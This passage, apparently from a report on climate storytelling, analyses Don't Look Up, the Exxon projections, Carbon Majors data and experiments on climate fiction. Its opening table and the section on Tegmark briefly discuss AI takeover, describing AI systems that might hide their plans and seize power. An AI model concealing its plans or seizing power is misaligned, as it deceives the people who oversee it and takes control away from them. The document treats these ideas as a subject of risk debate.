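| Date | Known about six months ahead | None; the harm has begun and is growing | Unknown and disputed, but there could be a decisive day | None; nobody could name the day on which people lost their influence |
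| Single cause | One object | Billions of people's emissions | AI systems that seize power, though many people helped to build them | Countless separate decisions to let AI replace people |
| Visibility | Anyone can see it near the end | People see local weather and have to infer the rest | The systems might hide their plans until late | People see each step, but it looks like ordinary business |
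| Who benefits from delay | A president and a mining venture, briefly | Fossil-fuel companies, and people now living who want cheap energy | Companies and countries racing to build the strongest AI | Almost anyone who saves money or effort by using AI |
| Does partial action help? | Hardly; a comet that still hits kills everyone | Yes; less warming means less harm | Perhaps, by gaining time, but partly controlling a hostile system may not be enough | Probably; people could keep their influence in some institutions |

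How people respond to a failure depends partly on whether they think partial action helps. Someone who thinks of climate change as a comet may decide, once governments miss a target, that it is too late to bother. Giving up would be reasonable if a comet were about to land, but it makes no sense for warming, because keeping it to two degrees instead of three is still worth fighting for.

The comet is more like an AI takeover than gradual disempowerment, mainly because a takeover could also end in a single catastrophe. Unlike the comet, though, a takeover might have no visible signs beforehand.

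### The reaction to the warning

Goldfarb asked McKay whether turning climate change into a comet had lost what makes the problem so difficult. McKay replied that Goldfarb had picked the wrong hyperobject, and that the one McKay cared about was "modern civilization's reaction to global warming", meaning the careers, profits and politics that the astronomers run into.

Seen this way, the film is much closer to a story of agentless catastrophe. The television hosts want a cheerful programme, the president wants votes and Isherwell wants minerals. Mindy becomes a celebrity and loses track of his message. Even the NASA official who helps the astronomers hopes the famous couple will stay together. None of these people wants the world to end, but together they let it happen, rather like the delegates at Robinson's emergency meeting.

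But McKay makes the failure much easier to film than the real one. It takes six months and a president could reverse it with one order, whereas governments of several parties have failed to stop climate change over decades. President Orlean, with her red-hatted supporters, plainly resembles Donald Trump, so McKay avoids people's opinions about the climate but provokes their opinions about Trump. George Marshall told DW that a president more like Barack Obama would have shown that inaction isn't confined to one side.

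Because the film is about people ignoring a warning, viewers can apply it to other warnings. McKay told Roberts that at test screenings about 60 to 65 per cent of the audience thought of the climate straight away, and 25 to 35 per cent, with some overlap, thought of Covid, although he had written the script before the pandemic. In *Science on Screen* (2025), a talk published on the blog My heart's in Accra, the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman was struck instead by how much influence the billionaire has over the president. Being open to different readings probably helped the film find its huge audience, but it also means many viewers may have learned nothing about climate change.

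### Did it change anyone's mind?

In *Narrative Transportation and the Persuasive Power of the Film Don't Look Up*, Merry and Payne analysed a survey of 2,045 Americans from April and May 2022 to study narrative transportation. This is the state of being absorbed in a story, and researchers think it is one way stories persuade. Among both Democrats and Republicans, viewers who had been deeply absorbed in the film held stronger pro-environmental attitudes.

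Merry and Payne had given more detail in a chapter of Buckley, Clayton and colleagues' *Faculty Research Report on American Public Opinion* (2023). Only 23 per cent of the sample had seen the film, or about 470 people, of whom roughly 130 were Republicans or leaned Republican. Viewers rated three statements about how absorbed they had been, such as "I was mentally involved in the film while I was watching it", and Merry and Payne averaged the ratings into a score from 1 to 5. Viewers who scored 4 or more were more worried about global warming, more motivated to act and more supportive of government action than people who hadn't seen the film. Those who scored between 3 and 4 were less motivated than non-viewers. Merry and Payne suggest that moderately absorbed viewers could still argue with the film in their heads.

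The chapter calls this an experiment, but nobody assigned people to watch the film or to be absorbed in it. Viewers who already worried about the climate may have enjoyed it more. One of the three statements was that the viewer could easily picture the film's events taking place, and someone who already thinks politicians ignore scientists would readily agree with that. The chapter also describes the changes in attitude as durable, although Merry and Payne had questioned people about the film only once and were still planning a follow-up.

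The climate communication group Potential Energy found a less encouraging pattern in a national survey with more than 2,700 responses. John Marshall and Jessica Lu report in *Did Don't Look Up cause more people to look up?* that support for immediate government action was 1 per cent higher among Democrats who had watched the film, 9 per cent higher among independents and 15 per cent lower among Republicans. People chose whether to watch, and that choice alone could produce these differences, though Marshall and Lu attribute them to watching the film.

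Suppose there are 1,000 Republicans. Of these, 350 follow politics closely, and 20 per cent of them support immediate action. The other 650 pay little attention, and 50 per cent of them support it. Now suppose that 150 of the first group and 50 of the second watch a much-discussed political satire, and that nobody changes their mind.

- Viewers: 30 + 25 = 55 supporters out of 200, or 27.5 per cent.
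- Non-viewers: 40 + 300 = 340 supporters out of 800, or 42.5 per cent.

In this invented example, support is 15 percentage points lower among the viewers, though the film had no effect on anyone. In reality, the film may have annoyed Republicans. A survey of this kind can't show which explanation is right.

The two surveys don't contradict each other about Republicans. Potential Energy grouped all Republican viewers together, while Merry and Payne separated them by how absorbed they were, and Republicans were on average less absorbed than Democrats. A few Republicans could have loved the film and cared about the climate while a larger number did neither. To measure the film's effect, researchers would have to randomly assign people to watch it or not, as they have done with other climate stories.

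### A public that can only watch

Ordinary people in *Don't Look Up* have very little to do. They cheer at rallies, share jokes online and listen to a pop star tell them to trust scientists. Kate joins some activists, but they hardly affect the plot. Corser observes that the astronomers' campaign is powerless, so they calmly wait to die. Real people often have some political influence when they act together. The richest can also cut much of their own emissions, and a comet story has no equivalent to that.

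One result in Merry and Payne's chapter fits this criticism. Deeply absorbed viewers were more likely than non-viewers to say that they could take action against climate change, but no more likely to think that cutting their own emissions would make a difference or that climate change could be stopped. This too is only a correlation, so it doesn't show that the film made anyone feel helpless.

McKay defends the unhappy ending because he thinks people watch the real crisis as they watch films, expecting somebody to save them. He was terrified before the first test screening, but the ending was the audience's favourite part, and people said they were tired of false happy endings.

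A comet story can end unhappily without a passive public. Netflix Tudum's *How Does 'Don't Look Up' End?* includes an alternative ending by the meteorologist Eric Holthaus, in which Kate's uprising spreads around the world. Local aid groups organise, and leaders from countries such as the Marshall Islands, India and Bolivia form a council to plan their own mission. McKay could have shown people trying this and failing. Stopping a comet still requires a rocket launch, though, which limits what the public can attempt.

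### Tegmark's asteroid

In April 2023 Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, applied the film to AI in an essay for TIME, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark 2023). His institute had just called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Tegmark asks readers to imagine that half of all astronomers gave an approaching asteroid at least a 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity. He expects people would rush to deflect it. He then cites a survey in which half of AI researchers gave AI at least the same chance, and says the response has been mostly denial, mockery and resignation.

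Tegmark calls the film an "even better parody" of the reaction to AI than of the reaction to climate change. His essay lists excuses. Some people say the asteroid won't arrive for a long time, or that talking about it distracts from more urgent problems. Others don't want to deflect it because it is valuable, which is Isherwell's argument applied to the profits from AI. Tegmark jokes that people who oppose a pause because China might get ahead are saying "Let's make the asteroid hit the U.S. first." Sirota, whose joke had given McKay the idea for the film, later interviewed Tegmark about AI on the podcast Lever Time.

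In one respect, AI is more like climate change than like a comet. Tegmark writes that "no player can pause alone", because a company that stops will fall behind its rivals. McKay's story leaves out this problem, which is close to Gardiner's dilemma.

A more basic objection is that the analogy assumes the danger is real. Everyone who doubts the comet is wrong, because McKay made it real and had other scientists check the calculations, but critics of AI warnings dispute the danger itself. Quillette's *One Year Since the AI Pause Petition* (2024) argues in its subtitle that imagining something terrible doesn't mean it will happen. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* treats the idea that AI could destroy humanity as a story that the AI industry has imposed.

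Tegmark imagines an asteroid with a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. It would be absurd to ignore it until the figure reached 100, and Oreskes and Conway's historian makes the same complaint about scientists who waited for 95 per cent certainty. But Tegmark's figure comes from asking researchers for their opinions about something that has never happened, whereas astronomers get such a figure by measuring an object's path, and further observations usually move the figure towards zero or certainty.

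An object's orbit also shows both that it exists and whether it will hit. With AI, these questions need separate evidence. Rapid progress is strong evidence that AI far more capable than people is coming, which makes "there is no asteroid" a poor excuse. It is much weaker evidence about whether such an AI would turn against people or escape their control.

People who agree about the odds may still disagree about what to do. RealClimate (2022) criticises "tornado politics", the assumption that science alone can settle a policy, because decisions also depend on values. Nobody wants a comet to land, and the minerals it carries are mainly a joke. But a patient with an incurable disease might accept more risk from AI than a healthy person would, in the hope that it finds a treatment.

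The excuses on Tegmark's list were still common in 2026. That September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Ringer's *The AI Apocalypse Bracket* (2026) treated this as comedy, as McKay's television hosts might have. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons. In the film, anyone who raised other problems would look foolish because the comet is certain to hit. The problems Lennard raises already exist, so her argument deserves an answer on its merits, even if it resembles one of the excuses on Tegmark's list.

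Some researchers may also be poor messengers, as Mindy is when he first tries to explain the comet. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, wennerberg (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. To wennerberg, this sounds like a fun fact. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance that AI makes normal life impossible within a year at perhaps 20 per cent, but surrounded the figure with dry qualifications.

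Gradual disempowerment is hard to fit into Tegmark's comparison, in which the asteroid stands for extinction. He mentions "human enfeeblement" only in a long list of side effects that would stop mattering if superintelligence killed everyone. A society that handed its decisions to AI one at a time could follow the film's advice to look up and still see no threat.

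## Should climate stories make fossil-fuel companies the villains?

Some journalists and screenwriters argue that climate change only looks as if it has no culprit, because companies dug up and sold nearly all the coal, oil and gas behind it, whereas nobody made McKay's comet. The Nation's *The Climate Crisis Is a Crime Story* points out that more than half of the greenhouse gases now warming the planet entered the air after 1990, when Exxon and other oil companies already knew what their products would do. If they are right, writers have always had an opponent, the part of a conventional plot that sea-level rise most obviously lacks.

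### What "traced to" means

The most quoted figures come from Carbon Majors, a database that Richard Heede of the Climate Accountability Institute first published in 2013 and that the British think tank InfluenceMap now maintains. InfluenceMap's *Carbon Majors 2024 Data Update* traces more than half of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement in 2024 to 32 companies, down from 38 five years earlier. Saudi Aramco comes first with 4.28 per cent, ahead of Coal India and China's CHN Energy with about 3.9 per cent each. The database attributes 70 per cent of such emissions since 1750 to 178 producers.

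The emissions "traced to" these companies come mostly from fuel that they produced, whoever burned it. InfluenceMap calculates how much carbon dioxide each company's oil, gas or coal releases when burned, and this accounts for nearly 90 per cent of the emissions in the database. The rest comes mainly from the companies' own operations, such as flaring gas and leaking methane. According to its methodology page, Carbon Majors excludes oil that a company buys from another to refine or resell, so each barrel counts only for the company that pumped it.

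The same tonne of carbon dioxide can appear in a driver's carbon footprint, in France's national total and in Saudi Aramco's. InfluenceMap's database shows who took the carbon out of the ground, but not how to divide the blame between the company and the driver. The fall from 38 companies to 32 is partly due to acquisitions, because InfluenceMap assigns all of an acquired company's past production to the buyer. InfluenceMap adds that the largest producers have also been expanding.

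A company's total emissions are large enough to connect with particular disasters, while those from a single drive are not. InfluenceMap cites a 2025 study in which Quilcaille and colleagues found that the emissions of any one of the 14 largest companies were enough to cause more than 50 heatwaves that would otherwise have been virtually impossible. Courts have begun to consider such evidence. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, sued the German energy company RWE over the danger that melting glaciers pose to his community. InfluenceMap traces 0.37 per cent of historical emissions to RWE. In May 2025 a German court dismissed his case but accepted that a company could in principle be liable for harm from climate change.

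### What Exxon's scientists expected

Selling a lot of fuel doesn't make a company a villain, since its customers wanted the fuel. The more serious charge is that companies knew about the harm and misled people about it. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) tested how much one company knew by collecting every global temperature projection they could find in Exxon's and later ExxonMobil's documents from 1977 to 2003. They found 16, in seven internal memos and five published papers, and most came from models the company's own scientists had built or run.

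Of the 16 projections, 10 (63 per cent) agreed with the warming that followed. The share rises to 10 out of 12 (83 per cent) if several scenarios from the same graph are counted as one projection. On average, Exxon's scientists expected 0.20 degrees Celsius of warming per decade, give or take 0.04, while academic and government scientists of the period expected 0.19.

Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its errors with those of a forecast of no temperature change. A perfect forecast scores 100 per cent, and anything below zero is worse than forecasting no change. Exxon's projections averaged 67 per cent, and the independent ones averaged 69 per cent. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen gave Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 per cent.

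In public the company's leaders sounded much less certain. In 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that people lacked the scientific understanding "to make reasonable predictions". His successor, Rex Tillerson, called climate models "not competent" in 2013. A 1988 internal memo had set out a public affairs strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions". Yet the company's own projections all ruled out zero human-caused warming.

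ExxonMobil rejects the accusation. In Scientific American's *Exxon's Own Models Predicted Global Warming*, spokesman Todd Spitler said that the company's understanding had developed alongside everyone else's, that it had made more than 50 peer-reviewed papers public, and that people who talk about how "Exxon Knew" are "wrong in their conclusions". This is a good answer to the claim that Exxon kept its research secret, since five of the twelve documents were published papers, but it doesn't explain why executives contradicted those papers. ExxonMobil has also accused Oreskes of a conflict of interest. A law firm that represents plaintiffs against oil companies paid her for three and a half hours of consulting in 2017, but it had no part in the study.

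### Advice to screenwriters

In 2022 Good Energy, the consultancy that helped to count climate change in films, published a guide for screenwriters. Its chapter *The Villain's Backstory*, by the journalist Amy Westervelt, tells the industry's history as a character's biography. The oil men hire public relations experts from the late nineteenth century onwards and help to fund *Louisiana Story* (1948), a romantic film about their business. In the 1970s Exxon hires eager young scientists to study the greenhouse effect. In the 1980s, as oil prices fall and regulation looms, the companies decide to fight, having "huddled in dark rooms". In 1998 oil companies and conservative groups draft a plan under which they will have won when average citizens "understand" the uncertainties of climate science (the quotation marks are in the original).

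Westervelt turns years of memos, budgets and advertising campaigns into a scene that somebody could film. The dark rooms are presumably a figure of speech, but they are the kind of detail a storyteller is tempted to add.

The guide also advises writers to stop making the audience feel guilty. Nosek's *Greenhouse Gaslighting* describes how BP popularised the idea of the carbon footprint in the 2000s, with a calculator for households and kits for schoolchildren. Chevron ran a similar campaign in 2008. Its posters at Washington transit stops showed wholesome-looking people promising to change their own habits (Jacquet 2017, *Guilt and Shame in U.S. Climate Change Communication*). Nosek thinks that people who worry about their own behaviour have less energy to ask where most emissions come from. Good Energy's *Climate Heroes Ain't Saints* gives a warning example in Chidi, the philosopher in the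 comedy *The Good Place*, who agonises over which kind of milk is less evil.

Medeiros, in *Who Needs Bad Guys When You Have Climate Villains?*, offers screenwriters a list of villains that includes the executive, the politician, the lobbyist, the "spin doctor" and the saboteur who infiltrates environmental groups. She notices that climate storytellers rail against "Big Oil" but seldom know who the people behind it are. Her executive doesn't help much with this, because he cares only about profit. Ed Garvey, who measured carbon dioxide for Exxon in the late 1970s, is a more interesting character than anyone on her list, because he did honest work for a company that later denied its implications. He told Scientific American that nobody tried to steer his team's research. When he later saw Exxon's advertisements denying climate change, he was disappointed but not surprised.

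### A billionaire, a pipeline and a lobbyist

Scott Z. Burns's Apple TV+ series *Extrapolations* (2023) runs from 2037 to 2070. Its main villain, Nick Bilton, is a technology billionaire like Isherwell in *Don't Look Up*, not an oil man. In the first episode, when people are desperate for fresh water, he uses his desalination patents to bargain for a weaker limit on warming at a climate conference. In the last, he stands trial for crimes against the environment. Burns holds him responsible for withholding remedies and growing rich from the emergency, although other people had caused most of the warming before he came to power. The series also punishes a property developer who wants to build a casino in the thawing Arctic and is killed by a walrus.

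The trial gives viewers a culprit and a verdict, but it also makes one man responsible for decades of delay. By 2070, thousands of politicians, investors and voters would have contributed to that delay.

Daniel Goldhaber's film *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2022) makes the oil industry the enemy but hardly shows anyone who runs it. Goldhaber adapted it from a book by Andreas Malm, who with Hornborg blamed the fossil economy on the owners of steam power. In the film, eight young people plan to bomb an oil pipeline in West Texas. Theo, who grew up near a refinery, is dying of leukaemia, and Dwayne's family lost land to the pipeline. For both, the industry is responsible for a direct injury, as the "Kampani" is in *Animal's People*. Only Xochitl, whose mother died in a heatwave, has lost someone to the climate, and no single company caused that death.

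Homemade explosives and the risk of arrest give Goldhaber all the suspense he needs, and he lets the characters argue about what the bomb will do. They hope to make oil a bad investment, but one of them worries that poor people will have to pay more for fuel. Goldhaber therefore at least mentions the other side of the problem, which is everyone who needs that fuel.

The narrator of Joe Murphy and Joe Robertson's play *Kyoto*, which the Royal Shakespeare Company first staged in 2024, is also its villain. He is Don Pearlman, a real American lawyer who lobbied for fossil-fuel interests at the climate talks of the 1990s. He delays the talks mainly through procedure, by encouraging friendly delegates to dispute the wording. Murphy and Robertson hold him responsible for this delay, but not for global warming itself. He fails to stop the delegates from adopting the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997.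 The world's fossil-fuel emissions were nevertheless about 60 per cent higher in 2024 than in 1997, partly because the United States never ratified the treaty and partly because the treaty set no limits for China or India.

### What a villain leaves out

A story with a villain usually ends when the hero beats him, so casting oil companies as the villains suggests that removing them would end the problem. InfluenceMap's figures make this doubtful. It traces 1.58 per cent of 2024's emissions to ExxonMobil, and 5.5 per cent to the five largest investor-owned companies together. If ExxonMobil closed, its customers would buy much of their fuel from other companies.

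Writers who chose fossil-fuel villains by their emissions would mostly choose state-owned companies. These account for 53.4 per cent of emissions, compared with 23.7 per cent for investor-owned companies, and states own or control all ten of the largest emitters. The Breakthrough Institute's *There Are No Villains in Climate Change* (2023) calls fossil-fuel extraction a "socialized industry" on such grounds. The Texan oil executive familiar from films is therefore not typical of the largest emitters.

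The Breakthrough Institute also argues that companies sell fossil fuels because people find them useful. Countries outside the mostly rich OECD used 302 exajoules of fossil energy in 2019, compared with 187 inside it, and this energy helped lift billions of people out of poverty. Fewer than a fifth of the world's people live in OECD countries, so people there used nearly three times as much each. But a story that blames everything on an executive leaves out the families who got their first refrigerator because a coal plant opened.

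Its last main argument is that there was little to replace fossil fuels with. Solar power still cost about $400 per megawatt-hour in 2010, and about $70 by 2023. This argument is the weakest of the three, because solar power became cheap partly through government support, and oil companies had lobbied against climate policy for years. The Breakthrough Institute concedes that progress could have come earlier and faster.

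### What happens when a message blames a company

Americans divide by party over whether to blame oil companies, though less sharply than one might expect. CleanTechnica's *89% Of Democrats, 42% Of Republicans Believe Big Oil To Blame* (2021) gives the split in its title. e-mc2.gr's *Fossil fuel messaging has won over Republican voters, poll reveals* describes a YouGov poll in which nearly two in three Republicans thought the companies at least somewhat responsible. Most Republicans opposed holding them accountable, even after hearing that the companies had knowingly misled the public. A film that proved the deception might not change these viewers' position, because they could believe it and still oppose holding the companies accountable.

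There are few experiments on this question. *New study examines fossil fuel industry communication and its public impacts*, a review from the George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication, found only 64 studies published between 1988 and 2025 on how fossil-fuel companies talk about the climate or how the public responds.

In *Cultural Characters and Climate Change*, Jones (2013) gave about 1,500 Americans either a list of facts or one of three stories about the climate. USA Today described what appears to be the same experiment. In one story, greedy companies and governments have nearly ruined the environment, and the heroes are environmental groups. In another, the villains are naive, self-interested people in government who stand in the way of the free market. Jones found that the stories affected people's sense of risk and their policy preferences mostly through the hero.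 This is some evidence against the view that a climate story needs a better villain. But each story had its own heroes, villains and solutions, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of blaming a company.

*Competing with big business*, a randomised public-health experiment with 6,000 people, is a closer test. It used messages in favour of stricter policies on alcohol and sugary drinks. Ordinary arguments plus a story raised support for the policy by 0.19 points compared with a control message (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.33). Arguments plus a warning about the industry's own messages raised it by 0.09 points, which could easily be chance (−0.06 to 0.23). With both the story and the warning, the increase was 0.10 points (−0.04 to 0.25). The intervals overlap so much that the warning may not have been worse than the story, but there is no sign that it helped. None of the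 messages significantly changed what people believed about the industry. People may feel differently about oil than about alcohol or sugary drinks, so this is only indirect evidence about climate stories.

### Lying about a known harm

A car dealer who knows that a car's brakes are failing but tells the buyer they are fine doesn't want a crash, and the buyer might have taken the car anyway. The lie is still wrong, and a particular person told it on a particular day. The same reasoning applies to oil companies. Nobody at Exxon wanted the planet to warm, but in 1997, during the final Kyoto negotiations, Exxon's Lee Raymond gave a speech in China questioning the need to cut emissions. Scientific American quotes his claim that waiting 20 years to act was "highly unlikely" to affect temperatures in the middle of the 21st century.

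Such a speech has what Collingwood called an "inside", which warming lacks. A writer can ask what Raymond was thinking on the plane. Supran and colleagues show what the company's scientists calculated and told managers, but not what Raymond thought, and he may have talked himself into disbelieving the scientists. A novelist or playwright can explore that possibility, and a self-deceived executive would probably make a better character than a greedy one.

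The amount of warming the deception caused is much harder to estimate. The Breakthrough Institute quotes the political scientists Dominik Stecula and Erik Merkley, who found little evidence that the denial campaign reached the public in a meaningful way, though they think it may well have influenced Republican politicians. If so, its most important audience was a few hundred legislators. A thriller could depict a group that small, but those legislators had little to do with the rapid growth of emissions in China and India.

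### Causing, profiting and obstructing

Arguments about villains often fail to distinguish between causing a harm, profiting from it and obstructing its remedy. Drivers, airlines, coal plants and oil producers all help to cause climate change. People other than shareholders also profit from it. In Alaska, a fund built on oil royalties pays residents a yearly dividend, whether or not they drive. A lobbyist who delays a treaty obstructs the remedy, even if he emits no more than his neighbours.

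ExxonMobil has done all three, which makes it a convenient villain, but the three don't always go together. InfluenceMap also grades companies from A+ to F on whether they support climate policy, and scores how actively they try to influence it.

| Company | Share of 2024 CO₂ emissions | Grade on climate policy | Intensity of engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco | 4.28% | D− | 10% |
| CHN Energy | 3.91% | C− | 12% |
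| ExxonMobil | 1.58% | D | 39% |
| BP | 0.80% | C− | 52% |
| Peabody Energy | 0.61% | F | 6% |

CHN Energy produces far more carbon than ExxonMobil but has a better grade and does less to influence policy. State-owned companies' low scores for the intensity of their lobbying may be misleading, though, because the governments that own them can obstruct climate policy themselves. At the COP30 climate conference in November 2025, more than 80 countries backed a roadmap for moving away from fossil fuels. Saudi Arabia was among the countries that blocked it, along with Russia, China and India, so Saudi Aramco did not need a lobbyist like Don Pearlman.

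Each kind of responsibility also calls for a different response. People who cause emissions because they have no other way to heat their homes need an alternative, and punishing them would achieve little. A government can charge large producers for their part in the damage, as New York is trying to do with a law that demands $75 billion from fossil-fuel companies, based on the emissions from the fuel each sold. It can also tax their profits. Journalists can expose obstruction, and courts can sometimes punish it, and even the Breakthrough Institute wants them to.

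Obstruction is also the easiest of the three to turn into a plot because nobody spends years delaying a treaty by accident, whereas people can cause warming or profit from it without thinking about it. A story about obstruction can truthfully explain why governments acted so late, as long as it doesn't leave the audience thinking that the lobbyists also produced the emissions.

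## Do climate stories change what people believe and do?

Few researchers had tried to measure what audiences take from climate stories before 2018. Most experiments that randomly assign people to a climate story or to something unrelated have found small changes in the direction the writers wanted, and these changes had usually shrunk when researchers followed up with the same people. But the participants read or watched because someone paid or asked them to, and they differ from the people who choose climate fiction for themselves.

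### Who reads climate fiction

Schneider-Mayerson (2018), in *The Influence of Climate Fiction*, surveyed 161 American readers of 19 works, among them *Flight Behavior*, *Solar* and *The Collapse of Western Civilization*. He recruited them in September 2016 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each reader had to describe the book's plot, which exposed anyone who had copied a summary. A random sample of 205 Mechanical Turk workers answered the same questions about themselves.

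| | Climate fiction readers | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 34 | 62.1% | 38.5% |
| Liberal or very liberal | 50.1% | 39.5% |
| Conservative or very conservative | 17.1% | 29.5% |
| Worried about climate change "a great deal" or "a fair amount" | 72.3% | 57.4% |

These figures can't show whether the books made readers more worried about climate change or whether people who were already worried were more likely to read them. Schneider-Mayerson suspects that the latter explains much of the gap, because the subject of most climate novels is clear from the back cover. A reader who thinks climate change is a hoax can therefore avoid them.

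When Schneider-Mayerson asked readers how the book they had read made them feel, only 26 per cent of the answers were even slightly positive. Oreskes and Conway's *The Collapse of Western Civilization* drew the strongest reactions, and one reader felt "uneasy, dark, and quite depressed". Schneider-Mayerson worries that people who feel helpless will avoid the subject. Yet 48.4 per cent of the readers had discussed the book with friends or family.

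A few readers noticed slow change for the first time. A very conservative court clerk from Tennessee said that Maggie Gee's *The Ice People* had made him think harder about the oceans. He reasoned that if they warm by a degree a year, they will be ten degrees warmer in a decade. He understood that small changes add up, but his rate was far too high, since the ocean surface has taken more than a century to warm by about one degree.

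Readers who want to act may not know what to do. *Does Climate Fiction Make a Difference?*, a Literary Hub essay by Schneider-Mayerson, describes a Texas teacher who reconsidered her values and priorities after reading *Flight Behavior*, and then switched to recyclable shopping bags. A story can also push people in a direction the author didn't intend. Schneider-Mayerson's second survey covered Paolo Bacigalupi's *The Water Knife*, a violent thriller about drought in the American Southwest, which seemed to attract more conservatives and moderates than other climate fiction. Many of its readers sympathised with the climate migrants. But a cashier from Pennsylvania, who called himself very liberal, came away frightened of what people without water might do to him to get an hour's access to his water.

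### Stories on the page

In *Environmental Literature as Persuasion*, Schneider-Mayerson, Gustafson and colleagues (2020) ran the first experiment on the immediate and delayed effects of reading climate fiction. They recruited Americans who were "Concerned" or "Cautious" about climate change, leaving out the most alarmed and the deniers. One group read Bacigalupi's "The Tamarisk Hunter", set in a future of permanent drought. Another read Helen Simpson's "In-Flight Entertainment", a realist story set in the present about how people deny or avoid the problem. A control group read a story by David Foster Wallace.

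Readers of either climate story became more worried about climate change than the control group and gave it a higher priority. They were also more likely to expect it to harm them personally and to lead to droughts, poverty and refugees. The effects were small to medium. When the researchers questioned the same people a month later, the differences were no longer statistically significant. In Grist's *With the world on fire*, Schneider-Mayerson said that nobody should expect a 20-page story to change a reader's life for ever.

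*Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations* (2024) reports a British trial that tested whether fiction works better than plain information. In March 2022, 1,085 adults took part. Some read about a day in the life of George, who chooses a vegan lunch and signs a petition asking his organisation to aim for net-zero emissions. Others read a text of similar length on the same themes, adapted from a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The control group read about a day on which George does nothing for the environment.

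People who read the scientific text scored 4.78 for support of climate policies, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who read the climate story about George scored 4.45, the same as those who read the control story about him, which never mentioned the climate. Intentions to take personal action followed the same pattern (3.85 for the scientific text, 3.52 for the climate story and 3.50 for the control).

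The scientific text also made people much sadder than the climate story did (4.22 versus 2.26 out of 7), and guiltier and more disappointed. This gives some reason to doubt Schneider-Mayerson's worry about gloomy novels, because the saddest group was also the most ready to act. But the scientific text described which changes in diet and energy would help, and many novels about a ruined future contain no such advice.

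George's story isn't a very demanding test of fiction, since few readers are likely to find it gripping. The researchers also turned it into an animation of five and a half minutes, which did better. People who watched it pledged an average of 47 pence out of a possible £1 to an environmental charity, compared with 39 pence in the control group. The overall comparison of formats fell just short of the usual standard for significance (p = 0.09), so this result needs repeating. The animation had no detectable effect on support for policies or intentions to act.

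Other experiments with texts have given equally mixed results. Malecki, Schneider-Mayerson and colleagues (2025), in *The role of hope and fear in the impact of climate fiction*, tested Robinson's *The Ministry for the Future* in the United States and India. According to Mongabay India's *How hope and fear in climate fiction impact climate action intentions* (2025), the novel made readers in both countries more hopeful and more afraid. It affected their intentions to act only in India, and only indirectly, meaning that the story strengthened certain emotions and people with stronger emotions reported stronger intentions. This is weaker evidence than finding that the readers as a whole intended to do more than the control group.

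In *Hope or fear?*, Koolen, van Amelsvoort and colleagues (2026) had 142 children listen to either hopeful or fearful passages from Hannah Gold's *The Last Bear*. The children's attitudes didn't change, and their intention to act on climate change fell slightly, whichever passages they had heard. Because every child heard part of the book, the study is better suited to comparing hope with fear than to comparing a story with no story. The small drop might come from restlessness in the classroom. Still, the result doesn't support reading the book aloud to encourage climate activism. The researchers also mention an American experiment with 438 people by Wong-Parodi and Feygina, in which stories about Arctic warming, including one about the harm to Santa Claus and his reindeer, seemed to weaken people's intentions to help.

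### Stories on the screen

*Climate Fiction, Real Impact* describes a trial of one episode of *Madam Secretary*, a drama on the American network CBS about a fictional secretary of state. In the episode, a "super typhoon" threatens the island nation of Nauru, and the secretary's team has to evacuate the whole population and find it a permanent home. Researchers chose at random which of 1,014 people would see the episode, and asked all of them about the climate before the viewing, straight afterwards, 3 to 5 days later and 7 to 10 days later. The episode strengthened several beliefs and attitudes. These effects tended to decline, but many were still present at the last interview.

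*Small Screen, Big Impact*, by Tiwathia, Thulin and colleagues, appears to describe the same trial. It reports that viewers also became more worried about climate change and more supportive of government action, and that many of the changes lasted "even two weeks", although the actual interval was 7 to 10 days.

These results are all answers to questions, which people can give without spending any money. Page, Ruebeck and Walsh (2023), in *The narrative of policy change*, looked at money as well. They recruited about 6,000 Americans who accepted that people cause climate change but didn't know that the government had recently made progress on it. Two-thirds of them watched a video about the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, the largest climate law in American history. Half of those then watched a five-minute animated story, which the three economists had written and produced for about $11,000.

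The story is about Annie, whose dog, Gilbert, dies in a heatwave. She is angry and sees no hope of change until she meets an old man who is organising a climate march. She recruits other people, thousands turn up to march for Gilbert, and she gives an interview that airs on television across the country. Eventually the government passes a climate law.

Everyone in the experiment had a chance to win $80 and could promise part of it to groups that lobby for climate policy. The control group promised an average of $14.94. Learning about the new law made no difference, but people who also saw the story promised $2.88 more, an increase of 19 per cent. They were also 54 per cent more likely to click on a map of upcoming climate marches, but few people clicked, so the increase was only 4.3 percentage points. The story had no detectable effect on whether they tried to email Congress.

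People sometimes give the answers they think an experimenter wants. To guard against this, Page and colleagues ran another survey one to four days later under a different researcher's name and said it was about politics in general. No participant reported seeing a connection. Those who had watched Annie's story still gave 16 per cent more to a climate group.

The story may have worked by persuading people that protest is worthwhile. It raised their belief that the government responds to citizens by about 0.5 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary), compared with 0.07 for the information about the law. The information slightly reduced people's desire for further government action, presumably because they thought the problem was already being dealt with.

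Annie's story differed from the video about the law in content as well as form, so this result doesn't prove that stories are better than facts. The story made an argument about protest that the video barely touched on, and a lecture on successful protest movements might have done as well. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, which tested messages that were not stories, found that the most consistently effective one stressed what people can achieve together and how good it feels. That message increased climate advocacy by up to 10 percentage points.

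The participants in Page and colleagues' experiment were also unusually receptive. All of them accepted the science, 59 per cent were Democrats and only 9 per cent were Republicans. The experiment therefore shows that a story can get sympathetic people to do a little more, which is useful to campaigners, but it did not test whether a story can convert opponents.

### Are stories more persuasive than facts?

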